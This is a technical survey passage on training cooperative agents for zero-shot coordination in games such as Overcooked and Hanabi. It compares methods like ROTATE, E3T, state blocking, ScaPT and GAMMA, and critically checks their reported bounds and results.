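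ROTATE's competence terms exclude D only if their total weight, W, is large enough. For a cooperator that plays B, the objective is 2 × 1.9 + 0.9 × W for a partner that plays D, and 2 × 1 + W for one that plays C. The objective therefore favours D until W reaches 18, and Wang and colleagues used totals between 6 and 20 in their six tasks. The rationality constraint also fails to exclude the halting robot, which is a best response to a teammate who keeps clear, because its behaviour when crowded never affects their score. Wang and colleagues note that neither condition implies the other.

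Checking whether a policy is a best response to some teammate is difficult, so Lauffer and colleagues build the constraint into training.

1. Give each partner a manipulator, an extra agent that exists only during training.
2. Train the partner to maximise the game's ordinary score with its manipulator. Whatever it learns is then good play with someone.
3. Train the manipulator on the adversarial objective. It can't control the partner's actions, but its own play affects what the partner learns. The algorithm simulates the partner's next learning steps and adjusts the manipulator so that they lead towards the objective.
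4. Discard the manipulators.

Partners also play a small share of their games with one another for the ordinary score, so that they don't fail merely because the other agent is unfamiliar. Shares of 5–10% worked best for finding different conventions and 10–20% for making agents robust. If the share is too large, the manipulators lose their influence.

Lauffer and colleagues tested the method on pairs of partners in the Cramped Room kitchen. Plain cross-play minimisation scored 240 in self-play and 1.25 in cross-play, and CoMeDi scored 220 and 2. In both cases, agents in cross-play blocked the plate dispenser so that nobody could serve. With manipulators, the self-play and cross-play scores were both 240. CoMeDi's cooperator did well with people in the same kitchen, so either Lauffer and colleagues' settings brought out more sabotage or the cooperator learned useful play despite the sabotage.

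Lauffer and colleagues conclude that Cramped Room has very little real diversity, but another of their experiments suggests otherwise. They used a manipulator to train a partner against a fixed self-play agent. The agent scored 240 with its own copy but only 4.6 with the new partner. The agent's strategy relied on both chefs circling clockwise, while the new partner circled anticlockwise, which is equally sensible. The cross-play score of 240 may therefore mean that the two partners had learned to accommodate each other, which is good for robustness but leaves a population with little variety.

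They also compared two ways of finding weaknesses in a game where players earn a point by collecting coins of the same colour. A self-play agent scored 0.98 in training. A rational partner that tried to minimise its score left it at 0.96, while a rational partner that tried to maximise its regret cut it to 0.16. An agent trained against regret-maximising rational partners scored 0.84 and 0.85 under the two attacks. Maximising regret exposed the agent's weaknesses better than minimising its score, even when both searches excluded self-sabotage.

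The method takes a lot of computation. Cross-play minimisation took about twice as long as the basic training, and adding manipulators made it about three times slower again. The simulated learning steps give noisy estimates, so training needs large batches. Lauffer and colleagues have no proof that the method converges to rational policies.

### The cost of targeting the cooperator

ROTATE's computation grows only in proportion to the number of partners. In three of the kitchens, each of the 20 rounds used 16 million steps to train the partner and its best response and 6 million to train the cooperator, so generating partners took about 73% of the total. CoMeDi's listed settings are 38 million steps per partner in these kitchens, and the team stopped at ten partners because larger populations took too long. A self-play run for Fictitious Co-Play took 4 million steps and produced five checkpoints.

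Training the partner and its best response from scratch in every round is the main use of compute. The rounds must also run one after another, since each depends on the cooperator from the last. This lets each new partner target a weakness in the current cooperator, but this fails when the cooperator is already strong. In Asymmetric Advantages, the measured regret stayed below zero after the eighth of 30 rounds, meaning the cooperator did better with each new partner than the partner's own partially trained best response did. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to the cooperator's robustness and partly to too few training steps per round.

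The partners are also useful for training other agents. A new cooperator trained on the finished buffer matched ROTATE's own cooperator in three tasks and did worse in the other three.

In *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025) freeze a generative model trained to imitate cooperative partners, then search its inputs for the partner that gives the cooperator the highest regret. This avoids training a new partner network in each round. The search can't change the model's weights, which should keep it from producing partners that sabotage the game, but it can find only partners the model can imitate. Their cooperator outperformed five earlier methods when playing Overcooked with real people. In *Unsupervised Partner Design Enables Robust Ad-hoc Teamwork*, Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2026) go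 further by removing the pre-trained population. They generate partners while training the cooperator and choose those it can still learn from.

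## Mixing random actions into the partner

ROTATE spends about three quarters of its compute on training new partners. Efficient End-to-End Training, or E3T, trains none. Yan, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *An Efficient End-to-End Training Approach for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, pair the cooperator c with a copy of itself that acts at random with probability e at every step:

partner(a | s) = (1 − e) × c(a | s) + e / |A|,

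where |A| is the number of actions. The copy always uses the cooperator's latest weights, so there is no population to store and no second stage. Sometimes the random action happens to be the one the copy would have chosen anyway. With Overcooked's six actions and e = 0.5, a copy with one preferred action takes it 58% of the time.

### Splitting the maximum-entropy objective

The idea comes from Maximum Entropy training, which rewards partners for both their score and the entropy of their average policy. Yan and colleagues pursue the two goals separately.

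1. A policy that maximises only the score is an ordinary self-play policy, and the cooperator can fill that role.
2. A policy that maximises only entropy chooses uniformly at random, which takes no training.
3. Mixing them gives a partner that is partly skilled and partly random, and e sets the balance.

The mixture behaves differently from a policy trained on the combined objective. In a single choice, a policy that maximises reward plus α times entropy picks each action with probability proportional to exp(reward / α). Suppose one of six actions gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0. With α at 0.2, this policy takes the rewarded action 97% of the time, but it would choose evenly if all six gave the same reward. It acts randomly only where doing so loses little reward. An E3T partner with e = 0.5 misses the rewarded action 42% of the time, however large the reward.

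E3T also loses the part of the objective that makes partners differ from one another, because divergence is zero when there is only one partner. All of E3T's variety comes from randomness within that partner.

### Predicting the partner's next action

E3T also trains a network to predict what the partner will do next. The network takes the current state and the partner's last five state–action pairs and outputs a probability for each action. The cooperator receives this prediction as an extra input. No weights change during use, so the cooperator can adapt to an unfamiliar partner only through this prediction.

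The copy has the same input, but Yan and colleagues fill that input with a random distribution instead of real predictions. This makes the copy's behaviour more varied, and they argue that it also makes the copy resemble people who ignore their AI partner's plans. Results were slightly worse in most kitchens when the copy received real predictions.

In Coordination Ring, a predictor trained at e = 0.5 guessed a human proxy's next action correctly about 55% of the time, compared with about 40% at e = 0 and 17% by chance. It's less clear that the predictor learns to recognise different kinds of partner. The copy has no memory and its random actions are independent, so during training its next action depends only on the current state, and a perfect predictor would ignore the five earlier steps.

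### Hours and scores

Yan and colleagues timed the training of one model in Cramped Room and averaged scores with human proxies over five kitchens and five seeds. Population-based training, one of the baselines, lets a group of agents learn together and regularly replaces the worst with an altered copy of the best.

| Method | Training time (hours) | Score with human proxies |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.5 | 65.8 |
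| Population-based training | 2.7 | 66.8 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 7.6 | 71.7 |
| Maximum Entropy | 17.9 | 89.7 |
| E3T | 1.9 | 114.1 |

E3T trained in about a tenth of the time Maximum Entropy training took and scored 27% higher, but the comparison favours it in two ways. Its values of e are the ones that did best in a sweep with human proxies. The baselines also lack its predictor, which can be used without random partners. When Yan and colleagues added the predictor to self-play and to Maximum Entropy training, both did better with other agents.

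The time saved depends on the software and the population size. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) implemented the same methods in a newer library in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* and averaged the times over five kitchens. Self-play took 1 hour 33 minutes, E3T 1 hour 40, Maximum Entropy training with four partners 2 hours 42, and Fictitious Co-Play with ten partner runs 3 hours 12. E3T was still faster than the population methods, but less than twice as fast.

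Twenty people also played with the E3T and Maximum Entropy agents. Each person played 30 one-minute rounds, three with each agent in each kitchen. E3T had the higher average score, and participants rated it more intelligent and more cooperative in every kitchen. Scores for the other methods came from earlier papers with different participants, so those comparisons are weaker evidence.

Yan and colleagues tested E3T's two parts separately, pairing the resulting agents with agents trained by other methods. The predictor alone beat self-play in all five kitchens. Random mixing alone, at e = 0.3, beat self-play in every kitchen except Forced Coordination, where neither chef can finish a soup alone. The two parts together had the highest average.

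The best amount of randomness depends on the partner and the kitchen. In Coordination Ring, scores rose and then fell as e increased from 0.1 to 0.9, peaking at 0.3 with other agents and 0.5 with human proxies. Yan and colleagues suggest that the proxies need less coordination because they often stand still. In Forced Coordination, the best value was 0, which reduces the method to self-play plus the predictor.

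Other teams' tests of E3T have given mixed results. The benchmark *ZSC-Eval* (2023) tests E3T without its predictor, so that all the methods have similar networks. It ranks seven methods in nine Overcooked kitchens at three population sizes. E3T came fifth or sixth in 19 of the 27 rankings, while plain self-play came last in 22. In preliminary experiments in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), E3T with its predictor beat every method except the paper's own. The predictor may account for much of this difference, though the tests differed in other ways too.

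### Checking the guarantees

Yan and colleagues prove three bounds. The first is a minimum for the partner's entropy:

H(partner) ≥ e × ln |A| − [e × ln e + |A| × (1 − e)].

With six actions and e = 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.90 − 2.65, or about −1.76. Entropy is never negative, so the bound gives no information until e reaches about three quarters. The bound is loose because the end of the proof bounds each of the cooperator's action probabilities by 1, which replaces their sum with |A|. Using their actual sum, 1, raises the bound at e = 0.5 to 0.74.

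A shorter argument gives a better bound. Entropy is concave, so a mixture's entropy is at least the weighted average of its parts' entropies. The random part has entropy ln 6 and weight e, so the partner's entropy is at least e × ln 6, or 0.90. The exact minimum is 1.35, which occurs when the copy has one preferred action, and the maximum possible is 1.79. The partner is therefore random, but as with the two identical coin-flippers, this doesn't show that it covers more than one convention.

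The second bound limits how much skill the cooperator loses by training with a noisy partner. Let r be the largest reward per step, γ the discount factor, and c′ the best response to the noisy copy of c. Then

J(c′, c) ≥ J(c, c) − 4re / (1 − γ)².

1. The noisy copy's action probabilities are within total variation distance e of c's. Swapping one for the other therefore changes any teammate's return by at most d = 2re / (1 − γ)².
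2. So J(c′, c) is at least J(c′, noisy copy) − d.
3. Since c′ is the best response to the noisy copy, J(c′, noisy copy) is at least J(c, noisy copy).
4. Swapping the noisy copy back for c costs at most another d.

With r = 1, γ = 0.99 and e = 0.5, the upper bound on the loss is 20,000, although the highest possible return is 100. The bound is informative only when e is below 0.0025, which is one random action in 400.

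A sharper proof couldn't help much at e = 0.5, because the loss can actually occur. Suppose a pair earns 100 if the partner makes ten exact moves in a row, while the cooperator earns 1 by working alone. A noisy copy of the partner makes all ten moves about 0.5% of the time, so the joint plan earns only 0.46 on average. The cooperator therefore learns to work alone, and it earns 1 instead of 100 with a partner that makes no random moves. A similar effect may explain why random actions hurt in Forced Coordination.

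The third bound limits the loss from wrong predictions to 2γmr / (1 − γ)², where m is the largest total variation distance between the predicted and actual action probabilities. The proof includes the effect of a wrong prediction on later states but omits its effect on the immediate reward. Suppose two players score 1 at each step for choosing the same side. The partner goes left 60% of the time, but the predictor puts this at 40%, so m is 0.2. With γ at 0.01, the bound is 0.004, but the cooperator goes right and loses about 0.2. At γ = 0.99, the missing term is relatively small, but the bound is 3,960 when the maximum total reward is only 100.

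### What random actions can replace

Even a new partner who plays much like the cooperator will press the wrong key, hesitate or take a wasteful route. A copy of the cooperator that sometimes acts at random makes the same mistakes, so the cooperator learns to recover from them. This helps it handle unfamiliar situations, which accounted for much of the cross-play gap in Overcooked.

Yan and colleagues tested the mixture without the predictor in the three-against-one football scenario. They trained three policies per method and tried all six ways of combining attackers from different runs. Self-play teams scored in 79% of games in training and 7% when attackers came from different runs. With random mixing, the rates were 76% and 49%. The combined attackers were all trained with the same method, so the policies may simply have learned to play alike. *ZSC-Eval* used more varied partners in the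 same scenario and measured each agent's score as a fraction of what a best response would earn. Self-play reached 0.20, E3T 0.66 and the population methods 0.75 to 0.81. E3T reached 0.60 with e at 0.05, so a small share of random actions gave most of the benefit.

Random actions can't replace a partner that consistently follows another convention. In the game with ten meeting points, suppose the cooperator always goes to point 3. At e = 0.5, its noisy copy goes there 55% of the time and to each other point 5% of the time. If the copy goes to point 7 in one round, it is still most likely to go to point 3 in the next, so the cooperator's best reply is to ignore the copy's last choice and keep going to point 3. With a stranger who always goes to point 7, the cooperator would score 0 in every round because it never learned to copy its partner's last choice.

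Longer sequences of moves are even less likely to occur by chance. If another route through a kitchen takes eight moves that the copy would never choose itself, random actions at e = 0.5 produce all eight in a row about once in 430 million attempts. The E3T runs in Kang and colleagues' comparison lasted 30 million steps.

Independent random actions are also a rough model of hesitation. An Overcooked episode of 400 steps lasts about a minute, so a person who pauses for one second stands still for six or seven steps, which a noisy copy would almost never do. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (Simmons, De Ath and Everson, 2026) instead builds human limits into the partner. In its game, one player controls a spacecraft's main engine and the other its side thrusters. On average, the simulated partners see the game 80–110 milliseconds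 late, take another 60–80 to act and then need 120–150 to recover. They also miss small changes in speed and tilt.

Cooperators trained with these partners matched the strongest baselines in cross-play. Simmons and colleagues describe their results as preliminary, and their study with people is still to come. The method also loses E3T's main computational saving because it trains 45 partners, each with its own delays and vision.

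### When randomness makes agents agree

Randomness can also raise cross-play scores by leading separate runs to the same convention. Yan and colleagues show this in a 100-by-100 version of the table game used to test Trajectory Diversity. The first column, which earns a reward with either of two rows, is the best choice against a partner who picks rows at random. With e at 0.99, ten separate E3T runs reached the maximum cross-play score. At e = 1 the method failed because the player choosing a row had no reason to pick the two rows that earn a reward in the first column, which are slightly worse than the others against a random column.

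*High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for ordinary self-play with an entropy bonus. If the bonus is large enough, an idealised form of training converges to the same policy from any starting point. That policy treats interchangeable things alike, so it can't rely on an arbitrary code that favours one Hanabi colour. After training, each agent takes its most probable action.

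In two-player Hanabi, increasing the weight of the bonus from 0.01 to 0.05 raised the cross-play score from 15.45 to 24.45, while the self-play score barely changed, from 24.51 to 24.48. The higher cross-play score exceeds the 24.09 that Trajectory Diversity reached. Training required no partner population, though each run took more than 40 hours on one graphics processor.

The method fails where good play depends on the partner being reliable. In one small game, Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob must guess which, gaining 10 points if he is right and losing 10 if he is wrong. She can signal with a light, give up 8 points to show him the animal, or bail out for 1 point. Showing him is the best policy that needs no arbitrary code, and it earns 2 points. When the bonus is large enough to remove arbitrary codes, Bob guesses wrong so often in training that Alice learns to bail out. In Yokai, another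 cooperative game, the gap between self-play and cross-play closed only when the agents were too random to learn to play well. Even where the method works, it prepares agents for partners that avoid arbitrary conventions, and people may use them.

### State blocking

Kang and colleagues' own method, State-Blocked Coordination, also draws its partners from a single training process, but each partner behaves consistently for a whole episode. It trains two policies side by side.

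1. Choose one or a few states from those the agents have visited, and treat them as blocked for one episode.
2. Train a blocking-aware policy with copies of itself. It receives the blocked states as an input and loses reward for coming near them, so it has to find another way to do the task.
3. Train the cooperator on the ordinary reward, with a copy of itself in about half of its games and blocking-aware partners in the rest. The cooperator isn't told which states are blocked.

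A partner that must avoid the usual corridor learns to take another route and keeps to it. Its objective doesn't reward lowering anyone's score, so it has no incentive to sabotage the game. Blocking the only plate dispenser would still produce a useless partner, so the method estimates how much blocking each state lowers the expected return and gradually blocks the more damaging states less often. Both policies also use E3T's random actions and a simpler predictor that takes only the current state as input.

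The team compared cross-play scores over ten seeds in Overcooked and in a grid game where four agents earn the most by covering four different goals. There are 24 ways to assign the agents to the goals, and each training run settles on its own assignment.

| Game | Self-play | Fictitious Co-Play | E3T (e = 0.3) | State blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four goals | 77 | 236 | 131 | 957 |
| Counter Circuit | 32 | 107 | 38 | 168 |
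| Coordination Ring | 41 | 166 | 98 | 316 |
| Cramped Room | 187 | 227 | 165 | 256 |
| Forced Coordination | 10 | 140 | 105 | 160 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 499 | 479 | 226 | 493 |

All the methods scored at least 940 in the four-goal game when paired with copies of themselves, so E3T scored 131 because it failed to handle other conventions. When Kang and colleagues removed the blocking-aware partners from their method, its Overcooked average fell from 279 to 126, and its scores matched E3T's in every kitchen. Removing the predictor lowered the average only to 226.

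State blocking took 2 hours 27 minutes on average, about 50% longer than E3T for the same total number of game steps. The comparison somewhat overstates state blocking's advantage, because Kang and colleagues tuned its settings for each kitchen but kept E3T's e at 0.3 in all of them. State blocking also doesn't guarantee that its partners differ, since blocking two different states may lead to the same detour.

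In a study with 40 people, state blocking had the highest score in all five kitchens and the fewest collisions per delivery. E3T did much better with people than its cross-play scores suggested. Episodes with its agent averaged 2.6 deliveries, compared with 2.9 for state blocking, 2.1 for Maximum Entropy training and 1.4 for Fictitious Co-Play. Fictitious Co-Play had beaten E3T in cross-play in every kitchen. People in Overcooked may differ from the cooperator more in their slips and pauses than in their conventions. Consistent with this, most people in the CoMeDi study followed plain self-play's convention in Coordination Ring.

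## One network that plays many partners

Random actions take almost no computation, but they can't replace a partner that consistently follows another convention. A partner population can include such partners, but it requires a separate network and store of past games for each member. Several methods keep the population without the separate networks. Derek and Isola (2021), in *Adaptable Agent Populations via a Generative Model of Policies*, trained one model that turns a short vector of numbers into a policy, so a single set of weights represents a whole population. Lucas and Allen (2022), in *Any-Play*, applied a similar idea to Hanabi. One network receives a random code and plays in a style that depends on it, while a second learns to infer the code from the first network's actions and to respond well. NeuPL, a method for competitive games, also stores its strategies in one network.

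*Scalable Population Training for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hui, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents ScaPT, a method that combines a shared network with a term meant to keep the partners different.

### A shared body with small output modules

An ordinary Hanabi agent in these experiments has an input layer, a two-layer LSTM (a network that carries information from earlier steps) and a small output network. The output network computes a Q-value for each action, which estimates the total future reward if the agent takes that action now. The agent normally takes the action with the highest Q-value. ScaPT shares one input layer and one LSTM among K partners and gives each partner its own two-layer output module.

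With 512 units per layer, the LSTM has about 4.2 million weights. A module has about 0.27 million if its hidden layer is equally wide. Excluding the input layer, eight separate partners would need about 36 million weights, while eight modules on a shared body would need about 6.4 million.

The replay buffer, a large store of past games to learn from, takes up more memory than the weights, since even 36 million weights fit in less than 0.2 gigabytes. The usual population methods give every partner its own buffer, while ScaPT's modules share one. ScaPT also needs less computation to compare partners. It takes one pass through an LSTM to find what all K partners would do in the same situation, while K separate partners would take K passes.

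### The diversity term

Let U be the module that acts, H the history it has seen and A its action. Hui and colleagues want to maximise the conditional mutual information I(A; U | H), which measures how much the action reveals about the module once the history is known. It is the average over recorded moves of

ln( p(a | u, h) / p(a | h) ), where p(a | h) = Σᵢ p(uᵢ | h) × p(a | uᵢ, h).

A move scores highly if the module that made it was likely to make it and the other modules were not. This score is the divergence part of the maximum-entropy bonus, without the bonus's reward for randomness.

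Training can't maximise this quantity directly. The probability p(uᵢ | h) that module i is the one playing is hard to compute. A module that always takes its highest-valued action also gives no gradient to follow, because a small change in its weights usually leaves the action the same. Hui and colleagues therefore add a simpler penalty to the partners' ordinary learning loss:

partner loss = prediction error of Q(u, h, a) + α × [sum of Q(uᵢ, h, a) over all modules i other than u].

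Suppose module 1 hints red, and module 2 values hinting red at 10 points and hinting blue at 9.9. The penalty lowers module 2's value for red until module 2 chooses blue instead, losing 0.1 point. The penalty would be just as strong if blue were worth only 3 points. The prediction error corrects module 2's value for red only in games where module 2 hints red itself, so a large α can probably make a module avoid the only good move.

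Hui and colleagues tried six training arrangements. In the best one, the cooperator played with its own copies and with the partners, and the partners learned to play well with the cooperator. Because these partners keep learning, only the penalty stops them from all coming to play like the cooperator.

### What the theorem guarantees

The AAAI version of the work, *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (2026), describes the term as one that "guarantees population diversity". It supports this with a theorem about a single recorded move. Suppose module u took action a, and another module v also prefers a. If training lowers v's preference for a and leaves every other module's unchanged, the move's contribution to the estimated information does not fall.

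1. The contribution is ln( p(a | u, h) / p(a | h) ), and its numerator depends only on module u, which hasn't changed.
2. The denominator is a weighted average over all modules, and v's part of it can only shrink.
3. The ratio therefore stays the same or rises.

The theorem as written doesn't require v and u to be different modules, but its proof does. Suppose there are two equally likely modules, and module 1 always takes an action that module 2 takes half the time. When module 1 makes that move, its contribution is ln(1 / 0.75), or about 0.29. Lowering module 1's own probability to a half reduces the contribution to zero. The missing condition is harmless because the penalty never applies to the module that made the move.

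The other two conditions matter more. A training step changes the shared body as well as the module, so the other modules' preferences rarely stay fixed. An improvement on one move can also make the whole population less diverse. In the following example, each of four equally likely modules always gives one fixed hint. Training on module 1's move makes module 2 switch from red to blue.

| | Module 1 | Module 2 | Module 3 | Module 4 | Contribution of module 1's move | Information over all four |
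|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | red | red | blue | blue | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| After | red | blue | blue | blue | 1.39 | 0.56 |

The theorem's conditions and conclusion both hold, yet three modules now agree where two did before. Moves in which a module hinted blue will make the others less likely to hint blue, so longer training may well restore the balance, but the theorem doesn't cover that.

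Even a proof about the whole population would only cover differences in actions. Two modules that throw away different useless cards act differently, but a teammate can treat them as the same partner. Lucas and Allen built on a single-agent method, "Diversity Is All You Need", whose objective reduces the information between skill and action so that skills differ in the states they reach, not just in the movements that lead there. In Overcooked, *On the Interplay of Training Population Diversity, Theory of Mind* (2026) used quality-diversity algorithms, which search for many good solutions that behave differently, to build the most behaviourally diverse population in its comparison, but cooperators trained with that population did worse with strangers. None of the diversity measures it tried was a good predictor of how well cooperators would do.

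### The ceiling on the information

Writing the conditional mutual information in two ways shows that it has an upper limit. In both lines, H( · ) is entropy, and the H after the bar is the history.

- I(A; U | H) = H(U | H) − H(U | A, H). The first term is at most ln K because there are only K modules, and the second is never negative.
- I(A; U | H) = H(A | H) − H(A | U, H). The first term is at most ln |A|, where |A| is the number of actions, and the second is never negative.

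The information can't exceed the smaller of ln K and ln |A|, where K is the number of modules and |A| is the number of actions. In two-player Hanabi, a player can play or discard any of five cards and hint any of five colours or five ranks. That makes 20 actions, and ln 20 is 3.00, but with only five modules the limit is ln 5, or 1.61. Overcooked has six actions, so adding a seventh module doesn't raise the limit above ln 6, or 1.79. If each of the seven modules always takes the same action in a given state, then in every state at least two of them must choose the same action.

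The total over a whole episode has a much tighter limit, ln K, which is also the limit of the plain trajectory divergence. Suppose two modules play ten rounds of the meeting-point game, and each always goes to its own point. The first move reveals which module is playing, so it carries the full ln 2. Later moves carry no further information about the module, because the history already identifies it.

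The penalty that ScaPT trains on doesn't have this weakness. It leaves out the weights p(uᵢ | h), so it discourages matching actions at every step, whether or not the history has revealed the module. This probably makes it a better training signal than the quantity it replaces, but it also means that a guarantee about the original quantity implies little about the penalty.

### Results in Hanabi

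Hu and colleagues tried training a population in Hanabi before settling on Other-Play, but didn't get high cross-play scores. Hui and colleagues measured cross-play in two ways. The first pairs agents trained by the same method from different seeds. The second, which Lucas and Allen proposed, pairs the agent with partners from algorithms not designed for zero-shot coordination, in this case 40 agents from four kinds of self-play.

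The first experiment used the five-player game, with main memory limited to 128 gigabytes and graphics memory to 48. Trajectory Diversity and Maximum Entropy training need a replay buffer for each partner, so each method could fit only one partner.

| Method | Partners | Score between seeds | Score with outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Diversity | 1 | 4.17 | 4.22 |
| Maximum Entropy | 1 | 5.13 | 6.69 |
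| ScaPT | 5 | 11.07 | 11.35 |
| ScaPT | 8 | 10.61 | 11.39 |

ScaPT scored about twice as much as the other methods, but they had only one partner each and so no population to diversify. With one partner, the trajectory divergence is always zero and the entropy bonus only rewards that partner for acting randomly. The experiment is good evidence that ScaPT fits more partners into the same memory, but it doesn't show whether ScaPT's diversity term is better than those of the other methods.

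To compare the terms, Hui and colleagues put the rivals' objectives into the same shared network. With five partners in the two-player game, Maximum Entropy reached 20.09 between seeds and ScaPT 20.77, with standard errors of 0.69 and 0.40. With outsiders the scores were 15.64 and 15.95, with standard errors of about 3. Neither difference means much. Trajectory Diversity was further behind, at 15.95 and 14.13. (Off-Belief Learning, which trains no population, beat all of them between seeds with 23.80 but managed only 3.80 with outsiders.)

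They then varied the population size in the five-player game, again running every method in the shared network. Each cell gives the score between seeds, followed by the score with outsiders.

| Partners | Trajectory Diversity | Maximum Entropy | ScaPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.08 / 3.71 | 8.13 / 7.08 | 7.88 / 6.18 |
| 5 | 9.91 / 8.38 | 9.51 / 8.84 | 11.07 / 11.35 |
| 8 | 9.04 / 9.86 | 10.98 / 10.48 | 10.61 / 11.39 |
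| 15 | 8.98 / 9.01 | 6.78 / 8.25 | 8.40 / 9.10 |

Between seeds, Maximum Entropy's score rose from 5.13 with a single partner to 10.98 with eight partners in the shared network, close to ScaPT's best of 11.07. Most of ScaPT's advantage under the memory limit therefore came from the shared network, which also works with other diversity terms. ScaPT still scored higher with outsiders at five and eight partners, though each figure comes from only four seeds. The single-partner score of 5.13 may be unreliable, because Maximum Entropy's error margins with one partner and with two are identical on both measures (2.11 and 1.62), which looks like a copying error.

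All three methods did worse with fifteen partners than with eight. Hui and colleagues suggest that each algorithm has its own best population size. ScaPT's penalty adds up over all the other modules, so it has 4 terms with five modules and 14 with fifteen. Unless α falls to match, the pressure to act differently becomes 3.5 times as strong. The penalty can't be the whole explanation, because the other two methods declined without it. A single cooperator may have trouble telling fifteen partners apart, as the single Bob did in the signalling game.

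The penalty is necessary, however. When Hui and colleagues set α to 0 in the two-player game, the modules soon chose the same action almost every time. Training went smoothly, but the cooperator did badly with unfamiliar agents. Networks trained from independent seeds reach different conventions by chance, but modules that share a body and a task lose this source of variety. The modules stayed different at α = 1. Raising α to 10 made them no more different, and they played worse with their own copies.

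ScaPT's diversity term made more difference in one-shot table games with up to 100 rows and columns. With two partners on a 50-by-50 table, every method did well in self-play and badly in cross-play, though ScaPT kept some ability to coordinate. ScaPT's cross-play score rose markedly with 30 partners, while the rival population methods improved little with larger populations. The term suits one-shot games well because a different action in them is nearly always a different convention.

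Training one population took about 15 hours on two RTX 3090 graphics cards. With separate networks, training time and memory use grew roughly in proportion to the number of partners. With the shared network, they grew much more slowly.

### Sampling partners from a generative model

ScaPT requires choosing the number of partners in advance. In *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) train a model that can produce a new partner for every episode. Their method, GAMMA, works in three steps.

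1. Collect recorded games. These can come from people or from an existing partner population. In the second case, Liang and colleagues pair the members evenly with one another for 100,000 games.
2. Train a variational autoencoder on the games. This model has two halves. The encoder reads a player's episode and summarises its style as a vector z of 16 numbers. The decoder receives z and the player's own history and predicts the player's next action.
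3. Train the cooperator by reinforcement learning. At the start of each episode, draw a random z and let the decoder play the partner with that z throughout.

The autoencoder's training maximises

E[ Σₜ ln p(aₜ | z, history) ] − β × KL( q(z | episode) ‖ N(0, I) ).

The first part rewards the decoder for predicting the recorded actions. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, keeps the encoder's vectors close to a standard normal distribution N(0, I). Without it, the recorded styles could have gaps between them, and a random z would usually land in a gap, where the decoder was never trained to produce sensible play. A larger β reduces these gaps, but z then holds less detail about each style.

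If a few human games are available, Liang and colleagues encode them, average the resulting vectors, and draw new partners from a normal distribution centred on that average instead of on zero. They also fine-tune the decoder on the human games. Cooperators then practise mostly with partners that resemble people, while the model still benefits from the much larger set of simulated games.

GAMMA gets more variety from partners that have already been trained. It does not reduce the compute needed to train that original population, which it needs to learn from unless human games are plentiful. Training a cooperator takes about another day.

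### Results with people

Liang and colleagues recruited 80 people online to play one-minute rounds of Overcooked with nine agents. They used Counter Circuit and a harder version, Multi-strategy Counter, in which players can also cook with tomatoes and a wrong ingredient can ruin a soup. The table compares cooperators trained directly with a set of partners to cooperators trained with a generative model of those partners.

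| Source of partners | Counter Circuit, direct | Counter Circuit, generated | Multi-strategy, direct | Multi-strategy, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play | 26.2 | 57.9 | 34.4 | 65.4 |
| CoMeDi | 56.9 | 72.2 | 27.1 | 34.7 |
| Maximum Entropy | 76.2 | 81.1 | 64.0 | 88.3 |
| Human games | 53.5 | 59.7 | 85.3 | 77.5 |
| Maximum Entropy plus human games | – | 91.1 | – | 93.1 |

The generative model helped most where the original population was weak, and it more than doubled the Fictitious Co-Play score in Counter Circuit. Two of the eight comparisons, Maximum Entropy in Counter Circuit and human games in the harder kitchen, were not statistically significant. The generated partners did worse in the human games.

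The combination in the last row had the highest score in both kitchens. Liang and colleagues report that it beat the strongest baselines by 60% and 43%, but the scores in their table show smaller leads. It beat Maximum Entropy by 20% in Counter Circuit, and it beat the agent trained on human games by 9% in the harder kitchen, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.43). The agent trained on human games learned by playing with a policy that imitated a few dozen recorded games. Strouse and colleagues had found that Fictitious Co-Play outperformed such an agent, so the value of human data seems to depend on how many different strategies the kitchen allows.

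In the harder kitchen, CoMeDi's population never used tomatoes, and neither did the generative model trained on it, which explains the CoMeDi row. A tomato cook and an onion cook who share a pot can spoil the soup beyond repair, and CoMeDi's mixed play penalises pairs of conventions that do this. A generative model of this kind can blend the styles it has seen, but if a population covers only six of ten meeting points, nothing in the training data would lead the decoder to the other four.

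Chaudhary and colleagues search a frozen model of this kind for high-regret partners instead of drawing z at random. In a study with 40 people, the search beat GAMMA by 38% in the harder kitchen but made no significant difference in Counter Circuit. When they searched for the lowest score instead of the highest regret, they found partners that did little, including one that stood still in a corner, so freezing the model doesn't keep out partners that are useless for training.

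The vector z can also help the cooperator during play. When Liang and colleagues gave the cooperator its partner's z as an extra input, it learned faster at first, but its score later fell, which they attribute to overfitting to the encoder. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* groups the vectors into a small number of strategy types and trains a cooperator that takes the type as input. During a game, a fixed-share algorithm shifts weight towards the types that fit the partner's recent behaviour but always returns a little to the others, so the cooperator can switch quickly if the partner changes strategy. In an online study with a modified version of Overcooked, this agent outperformed the baselines when playing with unfamiliar people.

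## Diversity in zero-sum games

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so a trained agent has no partner to coordinate with and must perform well against anything an opponent might do. While a cooperative agent needs varied training partners so that a stranger will resemble one of them, a competitive population needs varied strategies so that no opponent can find a strategy that beats it. The population is also the finished player. At the start of each game, it draws one member at random, with fixed probabilities, and plays as that member throughout.

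### Exploitability and rock-paper-scissors

*Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) defines the exploitability of a pair of strategies as the average of what each player could gain by switching to a best response to the other. If it is zero, neither player can gain by switching, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium. In zero-sum games, equilibrium strategies from separate training runs are also safe against each other, so incompatible conventions are not a problem.

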